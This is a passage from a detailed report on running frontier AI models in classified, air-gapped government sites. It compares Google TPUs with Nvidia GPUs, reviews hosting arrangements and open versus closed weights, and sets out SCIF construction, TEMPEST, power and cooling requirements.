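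TPUs rely more than GPUs on a compiler, called XLA, which takes the model's whole calculation, merges steps where it can, plans memory use and produces a program for a particular arrangement of chips. XLA usually needs to know the size of each table of numbers in advance, but users' questions vary in length, so serving software prepares programs for several input sizes and pads each request up to the next size. Compiling takes time, and operators generally have to repeat it when they change the model or the number of chips it runs on. An air-gapped site therefore needs either the compiler inside the enclave or finished programs that exactly match its hardware.

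Until recently, a team that wanted to use TPUs often had to learn JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. Google began previewing native PyTorch support for TPUs in April 2026. In October, *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported new PyTorch-native versions of SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models. Both previously needed JAX to run on TPUs. Most PyTorch models can now run on a TPU without a rewrite.

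A model developed on GPUs may run on a TPU, but slowly. Developers often write their own GPU kernels for the slowest parts of a model, and these do not work on a TPU. Google provides a language called Pallas for writing replacements, but someone has to write and test them. In the earlier Nvidia test, better serving software tripled throughput on the same chips, which gives an idea of how much such tuning can help.

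### Scheduling

A scheduler assigns each copy of a model to specific chips and moves the work when a machine fails. GPU sites commonly use Kubernetes, open-source software that manages programs across many machines, or Slurm, which is popular in supercomputing. Both work without the internet, and Nvidia supplies add-ons that let Kubernetes detect the GPUs.

Google recommends Google Kubernetes Engine, its hosted version of Kubernetes, for TPUs. It also has Pathways, a system that coordinates very large numbers of TPUs. A TPU scheduler has to account for the physical layout, because the chips in a slice must be linked in the right pattern. Eight free TPUs scattered around a pod can't simply be used as a slice of eight. GPU schedulers have a simpler version of this problem, since a group of eight GPUs should be in one server or rack.

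### Why TPUs stayed in Google's buildings

Google began designing TPUs more than a decade ago for its own voice recognition and translation services (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google later rented them to outside customers over the internet, but its own staff still installed and repaired every machine. It could therefore design the chip, rack, cooling and network for its own buildings and manage the whole fleet with internal software. Nvidia's products had to work in other companies' servers, so Nvidia needed installers, manuals and diagnostic tools that people outside the company could use.

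In October 2026, Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian described the TPU product as a complete system, in which the chips come with optical networking, compilers and other software (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A buyer could do little with the chips alone.

When a customer rents TPUs, Google's cloud checks who the customer is, finds a free slice, sets up the links, starts the host, loads the software and monitors for faults. A disconnected site needs a local version of each service.

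Google already has many of them in the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* gives the services that its IL6 authorization covers. They include identity management, encryption keys, logging, monitoring, Kubernetes and a local store for software images. To add TPUs, Google would mainly have to package the parts closest to the chip:

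- drivers, firmware and a runtime that work without contacting Google
- the XLA compiler, in a fixed version that matches the model and the chips
- a scheduler that understands slices, and local control of any optical switches
- diagnostic tools, repair instructions and spare parts for staff who don't work in Google's data centers

The amount of work depends on the size of the site. Copper links connect the chips within each 32-chip group of the 8i, so a site with a single group could in principle do without optical switches and the software that controls them. Google has not said whether it would sell such a system.

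### Trainium, Amazon's equivalent

Like Google with the TPU, Amazon designed Trainium mainly for its own data centers and supplies a separate compiler and drivers for it. The main evidence that Trainium can handle frontier models comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* described a 5-gigawatt deal between Amazon and Anthropic to train and run Claude on Trainium.

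Amazon has an easier route into classified work with Trainium than Google has with TPUs, because Amazon already operates Secret and Top Secret cloud regions. It can install Trainium there and run it with its own cleared staff, without first turning the chip into a product for other operators. Its planned government expansion includes Trainium. The chip's weakness is the choice of models, since the Pentagon has been moving its classified work off Claude. An agency that chose Trainium would have to confirm that the developer of its preferred model supported the chip.

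### What is public about TPUs in classified systems

The idea of classified TPUs became public in April 2026, when The Information reported on talks between Google and the Pentagon in which GPU racks were the short-term step. According to Tom's Hardware, the report relied on two people with direct knowledge of the talks. It is evidence that both sides were interested in TPUs, but it gave no sign that they had agreed on a date or a number of chips, and the May announcement did not settle the matter.

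Google's IL6 list is firmer evidence, because Google publishes it for customers who have to know what they may use. Its entries under compute servers are general-purpose servers and GPU-enabled servers. The list also includes Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, but TPUs do not appear anywhere on it. Google last reviewed the list on April 20, 2026, the same month as the report of the talks, and the page still showed that date in September. The list therefore predates any result of the talks. It also does not cover Google's separate Top Secret authorization.

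Google's product announcements since then also point to GPUs. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) explains that the air-gapped version of the platform runs only on hardware that Google supplies. A customer therefore could not add TPUs on its own. In the same April post, Google announced support for Nvidia's B200 and B300 and said Gemini on the platform ran on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

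Lagonsin (2026) reported on October 30, in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, that B300 servers and the Gemini 3.5 Flash model had become generally available on the air-gapped platform. Google described the servers as the way to run Gemini there at production scale, and the report does not mention TPUs. General availability means only that Google will sell the product. The B300 may still lack approval for Secret data, because new hardware can need a new security review and the IL6 list does not specify which GPUs it covers.

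These announcements also weaken the argument that a site needs TPUs to run Gemini. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July that Google uses both TPUs and GPUs to serve its models. Google already maintains a GPU version of Gemini for customers without an internet connection.

Google now sells TPUs for use outside its own cloud, which removes one practical obstacle to using them at a classified site. Google did not name the buyers of its first deliveries, but Ghoshal noted that they could include governments. In October, Kurian said Google was now offering TPU systems for customers' own data centers and through other providers, including Oracle. Google says it has about 100 TPU customers, though many of them rent the chips in its cloud.

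Meta is the most useful example so far because it runs its own large data centers. Tom's Hardware reported in October that TPUs were serving AI in production there, so an outside company can evidently operate TPUs at scale. But Meta has a very large engineering staff and can call Google whenever something breaks, and a typical enclave would have neither advantage. Google has not said publicly whether any of the systems it has sold can run with no connection to Google.

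Google is aiming the TPU 8tx, the version with AMD hosts, more directly at this market. It adds confidential computing, which isolates data and weights even while the chip is using them, but Google still listed it as "coming soon" in November.

### The NATO claim

According to some secondary accounts, TPUs are already in use in the air-gapped system of NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. If the claim were true, Google would have a working example of TPUs in a classified system to show the Pentagon.

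The original announcement does not support this claim, because it does not name a chip. Google Cloud (2025) said that NATO's communications agency had chosen the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud for the center's classified work, and that installation would take place over the following months. In the same release, the agency's chief technology officer, Antonio Calderon, promised a "secure, resilient and scalable cloud environment", also without mentioning hardware. Breaking Defense covered the deal by quoting the release.

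The confusion may come from the standard company description at the bottom of the announcement, which lists "custom-built chips" among what Google's cloud business offers. Google's later announcements for the same product concern Nvidia GPUs, so the NATO system more likely uses GPUs, if it has accelerators at all.

As of early December 2026, no public source confirms the use of a TPU in a classified system in the United States or at NATO. Agencies could have deployed one secretly, and they would have reasons not to announce it. But Google would have a commercial reason to advertise such a deployment, and it has publicized much smaller additions to its air-gapped platform.

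### Making the choice

GPUs are the safer choice for a site that has to open soon because they run the widest range of models. Google Distributed Cloud offers Gemini and open models such as Gemma and Mistral on GPUs, and OpenAI and SpaceX have built their models mostly on Nvidia hardware. Agencies can also run Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated systems. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a Palantir product that lets agencies train these models on their own data and keep the weights.

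GPUs are also easier to staff. Far more engineers have worked with CUDA than with XLA, and the site can hire only the small fraction who have or can get a clearance. If one of the only two people on a team who understand the TPU compiler leaves, the site can't simply have Google's engineers log in to help.

The best argument for TPUs is supply. High-end GPUs are scarce worldwide, and a second source of chips could let the government add capacity sooner. TPUs may not help much in the short term, however. Pichai said that Google's first priority was to keep enough TPUs for its own frontier models, and Google expected to record most of the revenue from its TPU orders in 2027 or later. The two supply chains also overlap. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs, apparently also makes at least the main computing parts of the new TPUs, according to heise online's *Google introduces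 two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

Using TPUs at some sites would make the Pentagon as a whole less dependent on Nvidia, but a single site that ran Gemini on TPUs would depend on Google for the model, the chip, the compiler and probably the repairs. A dispute with Google like the one with Anthropic could then affect the site's hardware as well as its model. In the April talks, Google was seeking contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. With GPUs, a site that lost one developer's model could load another on the same machines.

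TPUs make more sense for a large site that expects to run mainly Gemini, that Google will operate, and that can wait for approval. An agency that starts with GPUs can keep the TPU option open by asking developers for models that run in vLLM or SGLang without special GPU kernels, and by testing those models on TPUs in an unclassified cloud first.

| | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Model availability | Gemini, most other proprietary models and nearly all open ones | Gemini, some use by Anthropic, and a growing number of open models |
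| Portability | The same software runs on many makers' servers and in every major cloud, with some retuning for new chips | PyTorch models now mostly run without a rewrite, but custom GPU kernels need replacing |
| Staff skills | Common, though cleared specialists are scarce | Rare outside Google and its largest customers |
| Supply | Scarce, but available from many server makers and clouds | Google serves its own needs first; outside deliveries began in 2026 |
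| Existing approvals | GPU-enabled servers are on Google's IL6 list | Absent from that list as of its April 2026 review; no classified use confirmed |
| Dependence on one vendor | Nvidia for the chip and CUDA, with a choice of servers, operators and models | Google for the chip, compiler and system, and often for the model too |
| Best suited to | A site that must open soon or wants several developers' models | A large, Google-run site that will mainly use Gemini and can wait |

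## Choosing who builds, owns and operates the system

An agency that has chosen GPUs or TPUs still has to decide who will buy them, where they will go and who will run them. The public record shows four arrangements. A cloud company can build a classified region, a group of data centers that it owns and reserves for classified work. It can also install a disconnected copy of its cloud in the agency's own building. A company that rents out GPUs can put them in an accredited building. Finally, the government can own the machines and load a model onto them.

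The agency usually depends on one supplier that operates the machines and another that developed the model, and either could leave. Most of the contracts are secret, so the table's entries on growth and on a supplier's departure are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| | Classified region | Disconnected cloud at the agency's site | Rented GPUs | Government-owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
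| Example | Amazon, Microsoft | Google Distributed Cloud | CoreWeave and Leidos (planned) | Venado at Los Alamos |
| Owner of the chips | The cloud company | The agency or a supplier, depending on the contract | Probably CoreWeave | The government |
| Holder of the weights | The cloud company | The agency's site, under the developer's controls | Whoever licenses the model, probably the agency | The government has a copy, often under license |
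| Employer of the cleared staff | The cloud company | Google, a partner or the agency | CoreWeave and Leidos | The agency or the contractor that runs its site |
| Speed of growth | Minutes if the region has idle chips, otherwise months or years | Weeks or months per order, within the building's power limit | Unknown | Slow, since each expansion needs a budget and a purchase |
| If the operator leaves | The agency moves its data and software to another cloud | The racks still work, but patches and repairs stop | The agency needs a new landlord for its model | The agency hires another contractor |
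| If the developer leaves | The agency picks another model from the catalog | The agency loads another model that the platform supports | The agency loads another model | The agency loads another model |

### Classified regions

Amazon opened its first Secret region in 2017 and runs two Top Secret regions, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). It opened a second Secret region, Secret-West, on October 22, 2025. Amazon's cloud division said customers could now spread a system across both Secret regions so that a failure in one would not stop their work (AWS, 2025). An AI service gets that protection only if each region has enough accelerators to run the model.

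Agencies reach models in these regions through Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs several developers' models behind one interface. Amazon brought Bedrock to its Top Secret cloud in January 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AWS News Feed (2025) described the service as "serverless", which means that customers send requests without managing any machines, and they never handle the model weights. Amazon promised not to retain what customers typed or share it with the developers.

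Microsoft works in a similar way with OpenAI's models. Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure OpenAI service had approval at both Secret and Top Secret by April 2025. In January 2026 it added GPT-5.2 at both levels, the month after OpenAI released the model to the public. A region with approvals and chips already in place can therefore receive a new model quickly.

A region's main attraction is that customers share its spare capacity. AWS says on its Secret cloud page that customers can start hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes. That is plausible for ordinary servers, but for accelerators it depends on how many idle ones are already in the region, and neither AWS nor Microsoft publishes that number.

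Losing a model developer does limited damage in a region. An agency that used Claude through Bedrock could switch to another model there without moving its documents, although it would have to rewrite and retest its instructions. Losing Amazon would be much worse, because the agency's storage, search and access rules would depend on Amazon's services. Discounts can deepen that dependence, because they lower the first bills but each system an agency builds with them makes leaving more expensive. In June 2026 Amazon announced a $1 billion framework of credits to speed up intelligence agencies' move to its cloud.

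### Amazon's Secret cloud for contractors

Defense contractors also hold classified information, such as weapon designs, and generally had to build their own computer systems for it. Amazon's Secret Cloud for Industry, which opened on June 30, 2026, lets them run classified work in Amazon's Secret-East region instead.

The service is for members of the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government lets private organizations hold classified material. Amazon lists defense contractors, federally funded research centers and university-affiliated research centers among those eligible. They must operate under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees their security. The defense contractor Northrop Grumman was the first to run classified work on the service.

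Amazon says its service lets contractors set up a new classified environment in days, compared with months if they buy hardware and prepare a building. A contractor still needs DCSA's approval and a private line from its own secure facility, and Amazon did not say how long those take. MeriTalk reported that Amazon worked with DCSA and DISA for several years before it could offer the service.

Contractors pay for what they use, and Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits to help them move. Amazon advertises generative AI as part of the service but did not name any models in the announcement.

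A small company may not have a secure room to connect from. AWS describes a partnership that gives approved companies access to classified facilities already connected to its Top Secret cloud. AWS says this takes weeks instead of years.

### How a disconnected cloud differs from an ordinary one

Cloud equipment installed in a customer's building normally stays connected to the provider's central systems, which check logins, record usage and send updates. Google designed the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud "to remain disconnected in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, which lists what the site must run itself instead.

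The system must confirm each user's identity before granting access. Google supplies software that controls what each user may do, and the agency can connect it to the login system its staff already use. That login system must be inside the enclave.

The site also keeps its own encryption keys. Google's design stores them in a cluster of three hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines that use a key without revealing it. A local certificate service gives each server a digital credential, which other servers check before they exchange data with it.

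Monitoring is the part of the staff's work that changes most. In an ordinary cloud, Google's engineers may notice a failing disk before the customer does. In the air-gapped version, logs and alerts go to local dashboards, and someone with a clearance has to watch them.

If the supplier charges by the token, the site also needs a local billing system to count usage, and it has to get the totals out of the enclave for an invoice. A flat fee avoids this. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) describes a flat fee for Gemini on Dell servers, with one license per server and no limit on use. Under that plan, the customer buys the hardware, Dell installs it, and Google deploys and updates the software. The offer may not extend to air-gapped sites, however, because Google itself supplies the hardware for those.

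The service catalog is much shorter than that of Google's public cloud. Customers can add other companies' products, such as databases and security tools, but must bring their own licenses. A local registry stores software images, and a scanner checks them for known flaws, using lists that staff must update periodically. Some services, such as translation, speech recognition and text recognition, need a GPU server of their own, which leaves fewer GPUs for the main model.

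A disconnected site cannot borrow capacity, so it has to ration what it has. Google's answer is a local "AI gateway", which Sambi described in April 2026. The gateway sends each request to a suitable model and to GPUs with room for it, and it enforces quotas so that urgent work goes first.

### Google's cloud at the agency's site

Google first surveys the building's space, power, cooling and connections, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. It then designs the system, and a hardware manufacturer ships finished racks to the site. Staff download the software on a connected computer and carry it in on a portable drive.

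Three groups then share the work, as Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains. Infrastructure operators install and repair the hardware, apply patches and respond to incidents. Platform administrators decide who may use what. Application operators run the programs that users see, including any AI models. An agency would normally want its own staff in the last two groups, because those groups control access to its documents. Infrastructure operators need the most specialized skills and may work for Google, a partner or the agency. In every case they need clearances, because they work directly on machines that hold secret data.

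An agency can also have someone else build the system. Cirrascale, which rents out AI computing, offers to host Gemini on Google's platform for public-sector clients.

The platform has government users outside the United States. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government bodies, including the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, among the early adopters of Gemini on the platform. The article does not report what they use Gemini for or how many GPUs they have.

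This arrangement puts a proprietary model's weights in a building the developer does not control. The Paypers reported that Google relies partly on confidential computing to protect Gemini's weights from the site's own staff when the model runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

If Google ended its support, the racks would keep working at first, because nothing in them has to contact Google, but an agency could not run them for long. Without security patches, the system would become harder to defend, and the official who accepted its risks could withdraw that acceptance.

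Amazon has a competing product called AI Factories, which puts Amazon-run Nvidia or Trainium chips in a customer's data center. The customer supplies space and power, and the system works like a private Amazon region. Amazon offers it for every classification level up to Top Secret. The only customer Amazon named at launch was Humain, a Saudi firm, so the announcement does not show that any classified site is operating.

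Google also makes a portable version of its air-gapped cloud, which it calls an appliance. It weighs about 100 pounds, and two people can carry it to a tent or a temporary headquarters. It contains three small servers and a network switch, and it serves one organization at a time. Google sets it up before delivery, the customer handles updates and monitoring while using it, and Google wipes it when the customer returns it. The encryption keys for its disks are on small security tokens that Google ships separately, so a thief who took only the box could not read the disks.

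The appliance is a poor fit for frontier models. Google Cloud's documentation for it lists translation, speech recognition and text recognition but not Gemini, and its three small servers could not hold a model as large as the one in the worked example. The same page lists the appliance as approved only for IL5, though the page may be out of date. A soldier could use the appliance to translate captured papers and later copy the results to a larger Google site.

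### Rented GPUs in an accredited building

CoreWeave, whose customers include leading AI developers, plans to enter classified work with Leidos, which has decades of experience building systems for defense and intelligence agencies. Under the plan CoreWeave (2026) announced on July 30, CoreWeave would supply the machines, network, storage and scheduling software inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos would connect them to agencies' systems, support the accreditation and run cyber operations.

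An agency might get newer chips this way, and software that CoreWeave has already tuned for training and inference. It would have more to arrange than in a region like Amazon's, because CoreWeave does not develop its own frontier model. The agency would need to license a model from a developer or use an open one, but it could later change models and stay with CoreWeave.

The plan is still far from a working service. The companies named no customer, site, size or opening date, and did not say who would own the buildings. They wrote that deployment would depend on "mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities", so it may need money that Congress has not yet provided. An agency with a deadline in 2027 should not rely on it without a signed delivery date.

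### Machines the government owns

The best-documented example of a frontier model running on government hardware is OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design lab in New Mexico. In August 2025, the lab announced that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining a GPU with a CPU. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment.

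In a passage that van der Weij quotes, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes an OpenAI representative bringing the weights to the lab in May 2025, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. Keating wrote that Venado moved to the secure network in August, while the lab's announcement that month placed the move "earlier this year". The license terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the lab could keep using o3 if OpenAI objected.

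Venado has about seven times as many GPUs as the 360 in the worked example, but they are older, and the scientists also need them for simulations. A lab official told Keating that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start. A cloud region could respond by moving idle chips to the busy service, but a supercomputer has a fixed size. The lab's next machine, planned for 2026, was for basic science.

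Contractors can staff a government-owned system. Triad National Security, a contractor, runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration. Its employees already had clearances and experience with very large machines. Most agencies would have to hire people with both.

Palantir's Nemotron product, announced in June 2026, applies this arrangement to open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* explains that agencies would run the models on their own infrastructure and could keep improving them with new data and user feedback without sending either outside. Neither company has named an agency using the product this way.

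The military has also run its own assistants. The Army's CamoGPT can process classified information on SIPRNet, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. The Air Force's unclassified NIPRGPT attracted about 700,000 users before the military shut it down at the end of 2025. The Army had already blocked it over cybersecurity and data governance concerns. A government-run system can therefore lose users when another part of the government blocks it, even if no company withdraws.

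### Open or closed weights

An agency can choose who owns the machines separately from who owns the model. Los Alamos runs a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, on government hardware. An agency could also run an open model in a company's cloud.

An advantage of open weights in an enclave is that nobody can easily take them back. An agency with a copy and a suitable license can run the model for as long as it has working chips, even if the developer goes bankrupt or objects to how the military uses it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that such objections are a practical concern. Some people would consider this independence from the developer a disadvantage, because a developer's refusal is one of the few outside limits on military uses of AI.

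Fine-tuning is another reason to prefer open weights. A model trained on Secret documents may repeat parts of them, so the enclave's operator has to treat the new weights as Secret. If the model is closed, the developer can't take those weights back to its own offices, even though they derive from its trade secret. An agency that fine-tunes an open model avoids this conflict and can keep the weights.

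Nvidia also argues that independent researchers can examine open models and find flaws that a single company would miss. That is true of testing, but nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by examining its weights. Open weights also help attackers, who can download the same model and practice on it until they find inputs that fool it. Customizing the model makes such attacks less reliable but does not rule them out.

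The main argument for closed models is quality. The strongest models are closed, and for an analyst with a hard problem, a better answer may matter more than owning the weights. Nvidia replies that strong open models can match frontier ones when combined with software built for a particular field. It offers no comparison to support this claim, and it has an interest in making it because it makes Nemotron and sells the chips to run it. An agency could also use the same software with a closed model, which would restore at least part of that model's lead.

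Several of the strongest open models, including Kimi, come from Chinese companies, and a US official is unlikely to approve one for Secret documents. The realistic candidates for American agencies are American models such as Nemotron and Google's Gemma, and perhaps those from Reflection, one of the Pentagon's eight partners.

With a closed model, the developer also tunes the serving software, fixes faults and tests each new version. An agency that takes an open model has to do this work itself or pay a contractor such as Palantir, so the model can be expensive to run even if it is free to download.

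The quality gap matters most for difficult analysis and long agent tasks. An open model may be good enough for translation, summaries and sorting documents, and an agency can check by giving open and closed models the same few hundred questions from its own work. The agency can also keep both. A second model's weights take about 1,000 gigabytes of disk space in the example, which costs very little, and a stored open model gives the agency something to run if a closed one becomes unavailable.

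### The choice for a small agency and a large one

Under the assumptions in the earlier worked example, an agency's 400 analysts would send 480 requests in the busiest hour, and the peak load would be 1,800 tokens a second. One server with eight B300 chips could process about 9,300 tokens a second, so the agency would need one server and a spare. At the commercial GB300 rates quoted earlier, the 16 chips in those two servers would cost roughly $0.3 million to $0.7 million a year.

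Staff would cost more than the chips. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one cleared engineer on duty at all times takes about five people. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $1.25 million a year.

The agency could instead rent from a classified region and pay by the token. If its analysts worked at the busy-hour rate for five hours a day, 250 days a year, they would use 5.4 billion tokens a year, which would cost $54,000 at an assumed $10 per million. Prices in classified regions are not public, but even at five times that price the bill would be $270,000, far less than the cost of owning the machines. If the analysts turned to agents and used 15 times as many tokens, the bill at $10 per million would be $810,000, still less than the salaries alone.

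A small agency should use an existing classified cloud region unless something rules that out, such as documents too tightly compartmented for a shared cloud or a need to keep working when the connection to the region fails. In that case, it could buy two servers and run an open model, and reduce staffing costs by leaving overnight faults until morning.

The choice is harder for an agency with 400,000 users because cost does not settle it. The agency needs 15 GB300 racks (1,080 GPUs), 14 for its peak and one spare. At the same commercial rates, the chips cost $22 million to $47 million a year. Fifty engineers at the assumed salary add $12.5 million, for a total of $34 million to $60 million before the building. Renting at $10 per million tokens costs $54 million, which is within that range, and a buyer of this size could probably negotiate a lower price.

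The region has the advantage of speed at first. Fortune (2026) reported that GenAI.mil reached more than half of the department's 3 million people within nine months. An agency that bought racks to meet its first-year estimate could run out of capacity long before it had money and space for more. Preparing a model for a new group of users is also hard work. A former defense official told Tucker that this was "arduous" on GenAI.mil because staff had to find computing power, track each user's security conditions and gather data for the model. A large agency can spread that effort over hundreds of thousands of people.

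The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* commits the department to an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". For an agency of this size, the cost of avoiding lock-in depends on how much protection it wants. Splitting the users equally between two clouds would take seven racks and a spare in each, if both halves are busy at the same times. That is 16 racks, compared with 15 for a single cloud. But if one provider left, the other could serve only half the load. The agency would need 30 racks for either cloud to serve everyone alone. It would be cheaper to split the users and, if one provider leaves, move routine questions to a smaller model until the other can add chips.

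The large agency would do best to start in two existing regions, with at least one open model approved in both. After measuring its use for a year, it could move the steady part of the load to its own machines if it had a building with enough power for them.

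## Preparing the building, power, cooling and network links

An agency that wants its own racks or a company that wants to enlarge a classified region needs a room that the government has approved for classified computing. This approval covers the walls, doors, alarms and wiring, and the computer system inside needs a separate authorization.

### The rules for a SCIF

Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010), requires all US intelligence agencies to follow the same building standards, so that one agency can use a SCIF that another has accredited. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the detailed instructions.

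An accrediting official decides whether a room qualifies, and reviews the concept, the construction security plan and the final design before construction starts. A site security manager writes the plan and inspects the work as it proceeds. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredits Navy SCIFs, according to a briefing by two Navy engineers, Lynch and Heup's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (2024). They tell project managers to ask at the outset whether the command has concept approval, who its site security manager is, how far along the security plan is, and what protection the room needs against electronic emissions.

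The perimeter includes the floor, the ceiling and every hole for a pipe or cable. Its required strength depends partly on how the room stores classified data. A data hall keeps the data on disks in running servers rather than in approved safes, so it will normally count as open storage. On a guarded military base or in a fenced compound, a standard wall with three layers of gypsum board is enough. Without such outer protection, the builder has to add steel mesh or plywood.

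A SCIF has one main door, with a high-security combination lock and an access control device. Emergency exits need an alarm that works day and night. When an intrusion alarm goes off in an open storage area, guards must arrive within 15 minutes if the site has outer layers of security and within five minutes if it doesn't. A remote data center with cheap power may therefore need its own guards.

Compartments complicate staffing. A SCIF can contain separate areas for particular compartments. Anyone with unrestricted access to the type of area meant for storage must be briefed into every compartment kept there. If several programs put their servers in one such area, a technician who repairs any of them needs all of those briefings or an escort.

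### Rooms for Secret data

A Secret enclave usually does not need a SCIF. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) requires one only for sensitive compartmented information, not for Secret or Top Secret information as such. An enclave on JWICS will normally need a SCIF because that network carries compartmented intelligence.

Servers holding Secret data can go in an open storage area, also called a secure room, which has its own manual and approval process. Under federal regulations, guards have 30 minutes to respond to the room's alarm, and the agency can skip the alarm if a cleared employee checks the room every four hours. The room still needs solid walls and controlled entry, but the agency avoids most of the SCIF paperwork, which makes Secret the easier level for a first installation.

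### Emissions, and red and black wiring

Computers give off faint radio signals, some of which vary with the data they are processing. A spy with a sensitive receiver nearby may be able to recover part of that data. Signals can also escape along power cables, metal pipes and network wires. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study and control of these leaks.

Engineers call equipment and cables red if they carry unencrypted classified data, and black if they carry only unclassified or encrypted data. When a red copper cable runs beside a black one, it can induce a weak copy of its signal in the black cable, which may carry it out of the building. Installers therefore keep the two apart and favor optical fiber, whose light signals induce no current in nearby wires.

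Liquid-cooled racks make this separation harder because building engineers prefer to monitor their pumps, flow meters and leak detectors from a central control room. Each monitoring line that leaves the hall needs its own isolation. It is simplest to keep the monitoring inside the hall, but then a cleared person has to watch it.

A certified TEMPEST authority, who is a government employee, reviews the plans and decides which countermeasures a SCIF needs. The 2021 specifications leave radio shielding, usually metal foil in the walls, to that person's judgment. The Navy, however, has required radio countermeasures in all its new SCIFs since January 2023. Adamo Security, a company that sells secure rooms, says a Navy message that July extended the rule to renovations. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, an article in the magazine In Compliance, warns that shielding designs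 under Directive 705 perform very differently from those under a National Security Agency (NSA) standard, 94-106, so a contract should specify which standard applies.

Britain is also paying more attention to emissions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Introduction of Emanation Protection* (2025) makes each project responsible for choosing its countermeasures and tells suppliers to consider now how they will find qualified specialists.

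The American standard is unsettled. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) described that year's update as the largest in 15 years and already in force. The update made shielding mandatory and required contractors to plan their upgrades by the end of 2025, according to the paper. But a government memo of May 4, 2026 dropped the planning requirement, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The real estate firm says that the 2021 version still applies and that a revision is coming, which may also cover rooms that are already accredited.

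An agency building an AI hall now would do well to include shielding even if the current standard doesn't require it, because adding it later could mean emptying the hall. The agency should first get the TEMPEST authority to recommend the shielding, since even exceeding the standard requires a waiver.

### How many AI racks fit in an older hall

Older data halls usually run out of power long before they run out of floor space. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025) says a 1.2-kilowatt GPU uses roughly a quarter as much power as an entire older rack, which implies about 4.8 kilowatts per rack. A GB300 rack draws up to 140 kilowatts, about as much as 29 older racks.

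Suppose an agency has an accredited hall that supplies 480 kilowatts to 100 older racks. If it removed all of them, it could power three GB300 racks, which would take 420 kilowatts and leave 60 for storage, search and logins. The enclave in the worked example needed five racks, so it would not fit, but the version with its weights stored at 4 bits would, since it needed only two racks and a spare.

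Older halls remove heat with air, but the GB300 rack needs liquid cooling. Server makers also sell air-cooled eight-GPU machines that draw about 14 kilowatts each. NVIDIA includes eight-GPU B200 systems in its reference design for government AI. The same 420 kilowatts would run 30 air-cooled servers with B300 chips, which would process about 280,000 tokens a second under the earlier assumptions, compared with 402,000 for the three GB300 racks. The agency would have to spread the servers out, because each produces about three times the heat of an older rack. This may still be the quickest route for a modest service at the Secret level, since it needs no new pipes.

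Neither option would leave much room for later hardware. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, from the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, reports that the power draw of AI racks has risen from about 120 kilowatts to several hundred, and forecasts one-megawatt racks soon. One such rack would need twice the power of the whole hall.

### Bringing water and power through the perimeter

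In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant passes through metal plates on the chips. A coolant distribution unit then transfers the heat from this closed loop to the building's water. The five racks in the worked example produce up to 700 kilowatts of heat. If the water warms by 10 °C, the hall needs about 17 liters a second (700 ÷ (4.2 × 10)). A supply pipe and a return pipe, each about four inches across, could carry that.

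The 2021 specifications don't forbid running cooling pipes into a SCIF, but they call for as few openings in the perimeter as possible. A metal pipe may need grounding or a short non-conducting section so that it can't carry signals out. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building can't pass through a SCIF without the accrediting official's approval. This can rule out a hall in a shared data center if other tenants' cooling pipes cross it.

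The rules on plumbing may become stricter. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that new provisions are pushing bathrooms and kitchens out of the secure area. The article does not mention cooling pipes, but a designer should show the accrediting official the plans for them early.

The designer must also choose where to put the distribution unit. If the unit is inside the perimeter, only the building's water crosses the wall, but everyone who repairs the pumps needs a clearance or an escort. If it is outside, mechanics without clearances can repair the pumps unescorted, but the fluid that cools the chips passes through a space where more people could tamper with it.

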